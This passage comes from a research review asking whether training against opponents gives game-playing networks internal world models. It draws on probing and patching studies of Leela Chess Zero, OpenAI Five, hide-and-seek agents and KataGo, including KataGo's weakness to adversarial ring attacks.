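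The players' screen also displays the status of the flags, so some probes may have found little more than the input. In one sequence, Jaderberg and colleagues traced which parts of the picture affected a unit that encodes whether an opponent holds the flag. At first the unit was most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag. After a player tagged that opponent, the unit was most sensitive to the status display. Sterelny calls this ability to follow one fact through two cues robust tracking, but neither cue was deceptive, so the example doesn't show that the network developed the ability because of deception. Training also included side tasks, such as predicting rewards, which could have encouraged the network to keep this information with or without an opponent.

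Jaderberg and colleagues trained some agents on a version of the game without opponents. These agents averaged 44 flags a match on that version, compared with 37 for agents trained on the full game. But apart from an untrained network, the published probe results cover only agents trained with opponents.

The agents won more often than strong human players on maps that neither had played before, so they had not just memorised particular maps. But two professional game testers practised against them on one fixed map for six hours, worked out which routes the agents preferred, and then won consistently by avoiding those routes. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. The probes show that these agents had a state representation, but not that it guided their play.

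### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base in games that last about 40 minutes. OpenAI Five learned the game by playing against current and past versions of itself, without a search program. A separate recurrent network controlled each of the five characters and carried an internal state from one moment to the next. OpenAI's main paper on the system, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describes attempts to predict future events from this state, to tell whether an agent was, for example, planning to attack a tower or only doing whatever damage it could in the next few seconds.

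Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small nonlinear networks to read the internal state and produce a number that is higher the sooner an event will happen. The target for this number at step t was

yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens at the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The agent takes about 7.5 steps a second, so the target is about 0.78 for an event 30 seconds away and 0.47 for one 90 seconds away.

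Raiman and colleagues report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a match against the world champions, OG, their decoder predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In the next game, it predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, then stopped predicting it when an enemy character came to defend the tower.

These predictions could come from the present situation rather than a plan. A spectator can often guess which tower a team will attack from where its players are heading, and the internal state probably includes that information. Raiman and colleagues don't report training a decoder on the agents' raw inputs, which would show how much the present situation explains. They also didn't alter the internal state to see whether the attack changed.

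The Dota 2 results for enemy attacks are more relevant to the effect of competition. Predictions of the team's own objectives reached their best by version 10,000 of the agent, but predictions of what the enemy would destroy were still improving at version 56,000. An agent can't plan its opponents' attacks, so this information has to be a forecast. A transition model would also have to include what the opponents would do if the agent acted differently. These results therefore show that the agent contains information about the future, but not whether it uses that information.

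### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Thomas McGrath and colleagues studied when the chess version of AlphaZero acquires human concepts, such as king safety, during training. They trained linear probes for many features at points throughout AlphaZero's training, as Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) explain in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero-style agents for the board game Hex, reports that the chess network learned to encode many standard chess concepts. It also mentions that in Go, AlphaZero used common human corner sequences for part of its training and then abandoned them.

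Lisa Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to people. Jenner and colleagues point out that neither this study nor the earlier one by McGrath and colleagues specifically tested for look-ahead. McGrath and colleagues' probes show that the network contains information about the current position in a form that people recognise, but not that the network uses it.

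Tomlin and colleagues' own experiment suggests that self-play isn't needed for such concepts. They collected 9,524 games of Go with written comments, and trained probes to predict from a network's activity whether a comment mentions a given Go term. One of their two networks had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. The scores below use the same measure as in capture the flag, written as fractions, so 0.5 is guessing:

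| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a corner approach | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Force | requiring an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Across all the words tested, the two networks' scores correlated at 0.97. The self-play network was slightly ahead on most terms, but its input also includes some of the game's history, which may explain its advantage on ko. The imitation network never played against an opponent in training, but it learned from games between players who were trying to win, so competition may still have shaped what it learned.

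### How Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built like AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues studied its neural network without the search. The network takes one position and returns move probabilities, and each of its 15 layers has separate activity for each of the 64 squares. A slightly smaller Leela network, also playing without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, well above most amateurs but below the best human players.

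Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so Leela makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They wanted positions that simple pattern matching is unlikely to solve. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line, they kept those in which Leela assigned at least 50% probability to every move by the winning side and a much smaller network assigned no more than 10% to any of them. They also required the small network to assign a high probability to the opponent's reply, so that the line was forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

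In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should have some internal activity that represents the later rook move.

To test this, they used activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece, choosing changes that made Leela reject the winning move but hardly affected the small network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activity at one square in one layer with the corresponding activity from the altered position.

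The altered square mattered most in the early layers. The square where the third move lands became important in the middle layers, and the first move's square became important in the last layers. At layer 10, replacing the activity for the third move's square reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the squares of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

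Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between squares. One head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Look-ahead requires this direction of flow because the later move has to influence the choice of the earlier one. Blocking this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

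Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. A knight head, for example, links squares a knight's move apart. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 such heads for knights, bishops and rooks. When the third move was a rook move, for example, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. This kind of blocking reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles whose lines continued beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. These heads therefore seem to help compute what the piece could do after its future move, which a representation of the present board would not include.

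A probe trained to identify the third move's landing square from inside Leela was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela. The 92% applies to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clearly best line. In a position with several reasonable replies, no probe could predict the third move so well, because that move would depend on the opponent's reply.

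These results show that Leela's network contains information about future moves and uses it in the selected puzzles. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games.

### Longer lines, alternatives and the opponent's reply

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found traces of Leela's fifth and seventh moves. The probe was less accurate for later moves. Its accuracy for the seventh move was low, but still higher than for an untrained network.

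Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so their results don't show whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which Leela divided its probability about equally between two first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line, as one would expect if the network weighs the later consequences of both.

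The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and Leela's next move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head matters much. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head matters more in lines that don't. This dependence on position type resembles the local rules inside Othello-GPT, but some of the same heads handle the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests a more general mechanism than a separate rule for each case. Cruz concludes that the evidence isn't enough to tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

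The opponent's moves matter surprisingly little in these tests. Jenner and colleagues found no large effect from disrupting the square of the opponent's reply, unless Leela's first move had landed there too. They suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply may not make Leela's first move look any worse. Cruz also found no significant direct role for the opponent's second or fourth moves, although probes could read some information about them. The clearest causal evidence of look-ahead therefore concerns Leela's own moves, and it doesn't show that the network simulates an opponent choosing among replies.

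### Correct solutions that Leela does not play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied chess puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They fed the activity from each layer into the part of the network that chooses moves, which shows what Leela would play if it stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles chosen by criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. In 87.3% of these "forgotten" puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead.

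Look-ahead was still working in these positions. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Blocking the same connection in L12H12 still reduced the probability of the right move. Leela also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move Leela chose.

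Sandmann and colleagues attribute the mistakes to learned preferences for safe play, which become stronger in the late layers. When they altered the activity at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the change probably does more than uncover solutions the network had already found.

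Preferring safety makes sense in most positions, and winning sacrifices are rare in ordinary play. How often a learner encounters a situation affects what it learns to do there, as in Autzen's model of predator detectors. The resulting network contains a partial model of future play and habits that sometimes override it.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in a newer Leela network. White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues broke the network's activity into sparse features and altered them to see which ones affected each move. Some features carried tactical information, including which squares White's bishop controls and which Black's rook defends. They traced the network's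 indecision to the excessive weight it gave to defensive considerations around White's pawn on g2.

This is only one position, but it is informative because a program that applied an accurate transition model to every legal move would always find a checkmate in one. The network evidently uses tactical information without fully simulating its options.

### The search program as a teacher

Leela's look-ahead is hard to credit to competition, mainly because the network learned from a search program that already contained the rules of chess. Like AlphaZero's network, it learns to match the search's move probabilities, which Sandmann and colleagues describe as the share of the search's visits that went to each first move. If the search made 800 visits and 744 of them began with the knight move to g6, the target for that move would be 93%.

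Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. The training target for such a position would therefore have included the result of looking ahead, computed with a transition model that programmers had written. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from competition less directly, because it was trained entirely on search results that an earlier model had produced.

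The network can't have copied the search step by step, because its targets contain only the final shares and not the lines that led to them. It had to learn its own way to predict the search's result, and representing future moves is a good way to do that. Leela's network therefore learned to look ahead, but this may be because it was trained to match the search, not because it played against an opponent.

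Competition still contributes to this training, because self-play determines which positions the network learns from and the search takes the opponent's good replies into account. But someone could run the same search on positions from human games or random play and train a network on the results. None of these studies compared Leela with such a network, so they can't separate the effect of self-play from the effect of the search.

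AlphaZero's network also learned from search results, so the concept studies have the same problem. The studies of the capture-the-flag and Dota 2 agents avoid it, but their only evidence comes from decoding. At least in a puzzle, planning can develop without an opponent or a search program to imitate, as it did in the Sokoban agent described earlier.

Two comparisons would help to separate the causes in chess. One would examine a network that learns by self-play from game results alone, without search targets. The other would examine a network that learns from a search program without self-play. Anian Ruoss and colleagues have already trained a network of the second kind on position evaluations from the conventional program Stockfish, and it plays about as well as the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to look ahead too,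 but they didn't examine it. If it has, chess networks don't need self-play to learn look-ahead.

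## Comparisons with training that has no opponent

Chess requires an opponent, but an agent can explore a world of physical objects alone. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used such a world in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) to compare agents that had played hide-and-seek with agents that had never had an opponent.

### Hide-and-seek

One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a simulated area with walls, boxes and two ramps. They can move around, grab objects and lock them so that the other team can't move them. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. After that, at each step, the hiders score 1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers score the opposite. Neither team scores for touching a box or a ramp.

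At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million games, the hiders began pushing boxes together and locking them to build shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to drag ramps to the shelters and climb in. Within 10 million more games, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the area before they built anything.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This works because the simulator lets agents move themselves even when they aren't on the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

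These strategies exploit physical facts. For example, an agent can use a ramp to get over a wall. An agent with an accurate transition model of ramps could have worked this out in its first game against a shelter. The seekers took tens of millions of games to learn it, which is long enough for trial and error to produce a habit of dragging ramps to walls without such a model.

A learning opponent was also not enough to produce all the strategies. In games with one hider, one seeker and seven boxes of fixed shape, all six stages appeared when the area had random walls, but only two without them. Both versions had learning opponents, so the difference came from the environment.

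Baker and colleagues also trained agents without an opponent, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar states, a method often called curiosity. An agent received 0.1/√N for a state it had visited N times, which is 0.1 on the first visit and 0.01 on the hundredth. The agents moved boxes a great deal when a state was defined only by where the boxes were on the floor, but much less when it also included rotation and velocity, or everything the agents could observe. The researchers therefore had to specify in advance which features were worth exploring, which they didn't have to do in hide-and-seek because competing with the other team gave agents a reason to move boxes.

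### What carried over to new tasks

Agents can handle boxes more without learning more about them. Baker and colleagues tested for this with five single-agent tasks, comparing agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents trained by curiosity and agents that started from scratch.

In four of the tasks, the agents trained further on the task itself, so the results show how quickly and how well they learned it. The object counting test was closer to a probe, because the researchers froze the network and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from its memory.

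| Task | What the agent must do | Result for agents from hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Remember how many of six boxes went left or right before walls hid them | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both alternatives |
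| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

Baker and colleagues describe the differences as "not drastic". They conclude that much of what the agents learned is entangled with hide-and-seek, so further training can't easily separate and reuse it. They conjecture that the agents reused learned features in the three tasks where they did better, and that the other two would have required reusing whole skills.

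The shelter result is the most surprising, because hiders build shelters in hide-and-seek. If their skill had relied on a decoupled representation of boxes, which many different behaviours could use, it should have been easier to apply to a cylinder. However, the researchers reset the network's final layer before each task. This layer helps turn internal activity into actions, so the reset may have removed part of the skill. They also inferred the entanglement from performance, without examining the network for it.

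They then repeated the tests on agents saved at each of the six stages. In lock and return, agents improved with every stage, and those from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. In the two construction tasks, agents from the first stage, which had not yet used any tools, did about as well as later ones.

In object counting, agents from the first stage did much better than every baseline, but agents from later stages had lost the ability. Baker and colleagues don't explain this loss. It may be because hiders in later stages lock objects in place, which leaves less to gain from tracking moving boxes that are out of sight. If so, competition first encouraged this state representation and then made it less useful.

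In *AgentGarten* (2026), a recent version of hide-and-seek, agents reached similar strategies much faster, beginning to build shelters and use ramps within a handful of games. They perceive the game through generated images, and after each round they write down what they learned in a "playbook" for the next agents to use. But these agents were large models that already had general knowledge of tools and space from earlier training. They probably knew what ramps do before the first game, so their success can't show whether an opponent teaches an agent this.

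### Planning in a puzzle

The Sokoban agent, whose internal plans guide its moves, is still the best evidence that an agent can learn a model without an opponent. Bush and colleagues found that the way those plans form strongly resembles parallelized bidirectional search, which works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet, extending several routes at once.

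To work backwards from a goal, the agent needs information about which pushes could lead there. The result therefore supports the view that it has a model of the consequences of its actions (a transition model), at least for pushing boxes. The resemblance to a search is a qualitative judgement, but it is supported by the fact that the plans appeared at about the same time in training as the agent began to benefit from extra computation during play. A planner could use that computation to extend or correct its routes, whereas a purely reactive policy would have no obvious use for it.

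However, Sokoban can't show how much an opponent would add. Nothing in the puzzle moves unless the player pushes it, so the agent never has to predict another agent's choice. The whole level is also visible, so the agent doesn't need a belief state.

Training without an opponent doesn't reliably produce an accurate model either, since some of the agents that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested earned high rewards despite predicting poorly. The researchers suggest that training for reward permits shortcuts that work only for the task. Alternatively, the parts of the network that choose actions and estimate rewards may hold predictive information that compensates for errors in the explicit model. An opponent might make such shortcuts less effective by seeking out situations where they fail, but the study didn't test this because it included no opponents.

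### Adversaries that disturb a simulated runner

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) came closer to changing only the adversary. They trained agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Some agents had no adversary. Others trained against three adversaries that slightly altered the agents' actions to make them fail. Another group faced adversaries that could also read the agent's internal activity and the actions it was about to take.

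The researchers trained 50 agents of each kind for 2.5 million steps and kept the best 25. They then removed the adversaries and tested the agents under 64 combinations of friction and body mass. Both groups trained with adversaries performed better across these combinations than the group trained without them. Letting the adversaries read the agent's internal activity made no clear difference. In the unchanged environment, all three groups performed about equally well.

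The adversaries could not change friction or mass, so the agents' robustness extended beyond the disturbances they had trained on, as it did for PAIRED's hopping robot. An agent might achieve this by modelling how its body responds to forces, or by running with a steadier gait that tolerates many kinds of error. Casper and colleagues didn't probe the agents to find out which. They also didn't train a comparison group with random disturbances of the same size, so the benefit may have come from any disturbance of that size rather than from a trained adversary.

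Their experiments with simulated football bear on the related question of how much an agent learns about its opponent by playing against it. Attackers trained for 50 million steps against fixed opponents. Those that could read the opponent's internal activity did as well after 5 million steps as ordinary attackers did after 50 million, and they performed better by the end of training.

The ordinary attackers had the same view of the pitch as their opponents, which had stopped learning, so they could in principle have learned to predict their opponents' moves. They evidently hadn't learned everything that would have helped them. But part of the advantage may have had nothing to do with prediction, because the opponent's internal activity also contains a trained network's summary of the state of play, which would be useful to any player.

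### Inferring a world model from tactics

Clever tactics are easy to mistake for evidence of an internal model. *Learning an Adversarial World Model for Automated Curriculum Generation in MARL* (Hill, 2025) describes a game in which an attacker creates enemy units at the top of a grid and four defenders try to stop them reaching the bottom. Hill calls the attacker an "implicit world model" because it learns to create situations that defeat the defenders. In another version of the paper, Hill calls the same network a generator.

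Two tactics became common. After 500 games, the trained attacker used flanking, in which it creates units near both edges of the grid, in 94.0% of games, compared with 10.3% for an attacker that acted at random. It used the tandem tactic, in which one unit follows another down the same lane, in 98.2% of games, compared with 6.73% for the random attacker.

Hill counts flanking whenever units appear near both edges within two steps, and the tandem tactic whenever a unit enters a lane that another unit entered on the previous step. With enough energy to create the units, a program that repeatedly placed them in lanes 0, 0, 9 and 9 would meet both definitions without any information about the defenders. The trained attacker may be more sophisticated, but the frequency of these tactics doesn't show that, and Hill didn't probe the attacker's small network.

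Hill's study is more useful for its comparison of opponents. When the attacker trained against defenders that acted at random, it used flanking in only 13.7% of games and the tandem tactic in 21.2%. These per-game figures exaggerate the effect of a learning opponent, because games against random defenders lasted 14 steps on average, compared with 83 when both sides learned. The attacker made 24 times as many tandem attacks per game against learning defenders, but only about four times as many per step.

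A difference of that size suggests that training against a learning opponent changed the attacker's behaviour. But random defenders are much weaker and less varied in their tactics than trained ones. The comparison doesn't include a competent opponent that has stopped learning, so it can't show whether the trained defenders had this effect because they adapted or because they were competent.

### The missing experiment

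No published experiment appears to vary only the opponent, keeping the environment and the amount of computation fixed, and then probe the resulting networks. Baker and colleagues' object-counting test read information from a frozen network, but their curiosity agents had no opponent and also had a different reward and different starting positions. Casper and colleagues made closer comparisons, as did Hill, but both measured only behaviour.

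Hide-and-seek would be a suitable game for the full experiment, with the seeker as the learner. Every seeker would have the same network, the same walls and objects, the same amount of practice and the same reward for keeping its target in view. Only the hider would differ:

| Hider | How it behaves |
|---|---|
| None | A motionless target takes its place |
| Scripted | It follows fixed rules, such as running behind the nearest wall |
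| Frozen | It has trained already and no longer learns |
| Borrowed | It is still learning, but from games against a different seeker |
| Learning | It learns from its games against this seeker |

A borrowed hider, which trains against a different seeker, would separate the effect of an adversary from that of good practice. Like the learning hider, it improves and changes its tactics, but it isn't trained to exploit this seeker's weaknesses. If seekers learned equally good models from both hiders, varied practice of increasing difficulty would be enough to explain the result. If they learned better models from the learning hider, the reason would probably be that it targets their weaknesses. The two seekers would have to improve at a similar rate, or the borrowed hider would become too easy or too difficult.

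The hider and seeker would also need separate networks. In Baker and colleagues' main experiments, both shared one network, so it learned from both sides of every game. A shared network would give the seekers trained against a learning hider more experience than the other seekers. Baker and colleagues found that separate networks also reached all six stages, but needed more games.

After training, researchers would feed every frozen network the same recorded games, because seekers that explored different places would otherwise produce different data for the probes. They could test for a state representation by probing for the positions of hiders and boxes that had gone out of sight, using an untrained network and the raw inputs as baselines. They could then change the position that a network encodes for a hidden hider and check whether the seeker searches in the new place.

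To test whether the seeker has a transition model, researchers would need its predictions about actions it didn't take, such as whether a particular ramp would get it over a particular wall. They would also need to score predictions about objects separately from predictions about hiders, because a seeker that has faced more skilled hiders may predict hiders better without predicting objects any better.

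## Attacks on Go programs as a test of what they represent

A trained attacker can test what a network has learned, because it searches for situations where the network fails. Researchers have studied such attacks most closely on KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. KataGo learned by playing against itself, using search to choose moves, much as AlphaZero did.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A group is alive if its owner can save it from capture whatever the opponent does.

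Like AlphaZero's network, KataGo's receives the whole board as input, but the input doesn't specify which groups are alive. Whether a group is alive depends on how play could continue, so a network that predicts this accurately must hold some information about future moves, even if only in compressed form.

### An opponent trained against a frozen program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze KataGo's weights and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary started from random play and faced successively stronger versions of KataGo. When searching possible continuations, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It couldn't read KataGo's weights, and during games it could only place stones or pass.

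The first adversary won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, then trained a second adversary, which exploited a weakness in how KataGo evaluates groups that form a closed ring.

The adversary begins by placing a small group that KataGo can surround. KataGo's stones form a ring around the group, and the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. It could have saved its ring with a simple move as late as move 188, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. The expert thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. In games like this, KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often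 until one move before the capture.

More search helps KataGo, but not enough. A visit is one step of the search, which adds one position to those it has examined:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary lost to amateurs, and its results on a public Go server gave it a novice's rank. If players take each colour equally often, no opponent can win more than half its games on average against an equilibrium strategy. The adversary won more than half its games against KataGo, so KataGo's self-play had stopped well short of equilibrium.

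The search has a perfect transition model, as AlphaZero's does, but it can follow only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. It relies on the network to choose which ones to follow and to judge the resulting positions. If the network rates a ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would save the ring.

Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions that KataGo had misplayed against an earlier version of the adversary. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games that the fully trained adversary won against KataGo at 1 million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

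### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other self-play programs. These rates are low, but a novice would normally win none, and the adversary's search was predicting KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing.

A person did much better after studying the adversary's games and using its method without a computer's help. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) article *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) identifies him as Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks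 against several more programs. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves or on the weights of one network.

### Why a ring might confuse the network

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. If each stone added its own liberties to a running total and passed the total on, the count for a row of stones would be correct because it would end at the last stone. A ring has no last stone, so the count would continue, and after two laps a ring with three liberties would appear to have six. Nobody has confirmed that KataGo does this, but the error would explain why it rates rings as so safe.

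Self-play was unlikely to correct such an error in KataGo, because rings are rare in normal games and both players use the same network. If that network rates rings as safe, neither player tries to capture one, so neither learns that rings can be captured. An optimised opponent finds gaps in a learner's reactions, but a copy of the learner is likely to miss the gaps they share.

### Activity on closed and broken rings

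Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with the ring closed and one in which they had broken it by recolouring one or two stones or moving a stone by one point. They chose changes that left the best next move and the fate of every group the same, so the change should hardly have affected KataGo's evaluation. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently.

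Layer 26 has 256 channels, each holding one number for each point on the board. Two or three of them differed strongly across the whole board. As a control, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels no longer stood out. The same channels also differed between the original KataGo and a later version that had trained on ring positions.

The effect is most visible at layer 26, but the version trained on ring positions already differed from the original in earlier layers, especially from about layer 21. Wang and colleagues accept that layer 26 may not be the root cause. They also didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. The channels might encode the ring itself or only reflect the network's mistaken confidence that it is winning.

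### Attempts to repair the fault

From December 2022, Wu started about one in 1,250 of KataGo's self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

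Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested attacks against later KataGo networks and two other defences. The table shows the results of the most successful ring attack on each network at high levels of search. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the defended network.

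| Defended network | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Attacker's training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | not reported | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% | 467% |

Another attack on the December 2023 network doesn't use rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

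For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. Each new KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, provided it could search a little. The next adversary usually found another kind of ring that differed in size, position or the small group inside it. To a human, these differences are subtle and make the ring no harder to defend. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the original network won 66% of games against the final one.

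The last defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test whether convolution caused the vulnerability. In a vision transformer, any point on the board can draw directly on information from any other, so the network doesn't have to pass totals from stone to stone. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play to about professional level. The original adversary, which hadn't trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a further-trained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The researchers conclude that convolution isn't the cause and name self-play as a likely remaining candidate, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

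*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) complicates both conclusions. It compares a convolutional network with a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers, both trained on a million human games without self-play. Each network played the original adversary 720 times from positions where a ring was already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70% of these games and the hybrid lost 24%.

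The architecture therefore seems to affect how well a network judges rings, even if transformers aren't immune. The convolutional network's losses also suggest that the weakness can arise without self-play, although some of those losses may reflect weak play in general. Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the hybrid, and the May 2023 KataGo also looked safe until someone trained a new attacker against it.

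### No general concept, or a gap in one

On one reading of these failures, KataGo has no general concept of a live group. It has many rules, like the local rules in Othello-GPT, that judge common shapes correctly but fail on rings. Training on ring positions would then add rules for the rings in the training data, and attackers would keep succeeding with new rings.

Alternatively, KataGo may have a general concept that fails only in positions it rarely saw in training. If so, training on a modest variety of rings should correct its judgement of all rings, including unfamiliar ones, and attackers should soon need to find a different weakness.

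The nine-round experiment fits the first reading better, since practice with several kinds of ring didn't protect the network from the next kind. Before the adversary discovered rings, it consistently beat KataGo with its search turned off by capturing large groups that were mostly not rings. KataGo's difficulty in judging large groups therefore isn't limited to one rare shape. Tseng and colleagues claim that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes at all. That is doubtful, because activity in layer 26 responds to whether a ring is closed.

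Some results favour the second reading. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against the final network from the nine rounds, starting from an adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. This attacker won 81% of games when the network used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The original KataGo had lost 97% to its own attacker at 4,096 visits, so the defence had made at least some attacks much harder. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might complete the repair, but in their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

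Win rates can't show whether KataGo has a general concept of a ring or only local rules, because each attacker is trained to find whatever failures remain. A network that judged 99% of rings correctly could still lose most of its games to an opponent that had learned to produce the other 1%. A fairer test would train KataGo on rings of certain sizes and positions, then measure its judgement on a fixed sample of different ones. It should improve on the whole sample if it has a general concept, but mainly on rings similar to those it trained on if it has only local rules.

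Even a network that no attacker could beat might not have the concept. One early version of KataGo resisted some of the adversary's attacks better than its stronger successors. Wang and colleagues think it made so many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead that some happened to save its groups, even though it didn't recognise the danger. A defended KataGo could similarly learn to avoid forming rings without learning to judge them, so the test would have to start from positions where the ring is already on the board.

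## Image networks trained against an adversary

KataGo was attacked only after its network had been trained through self-play. Researchers can train an image classifier against attacks at every step, and can easily train an otherwise identical classifier without them. Comparing the two comes closer than the game experiments to isolating how an adversary changes a network's internal features.

### The min-max objective

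Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of this training as

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The adversary picks a change δ from an allowed set S to maximise the classifier's error L on a picture x with label y, and training picks the parameters θ that minimise the average of those maximum errors. S usually contains every δ that alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε.

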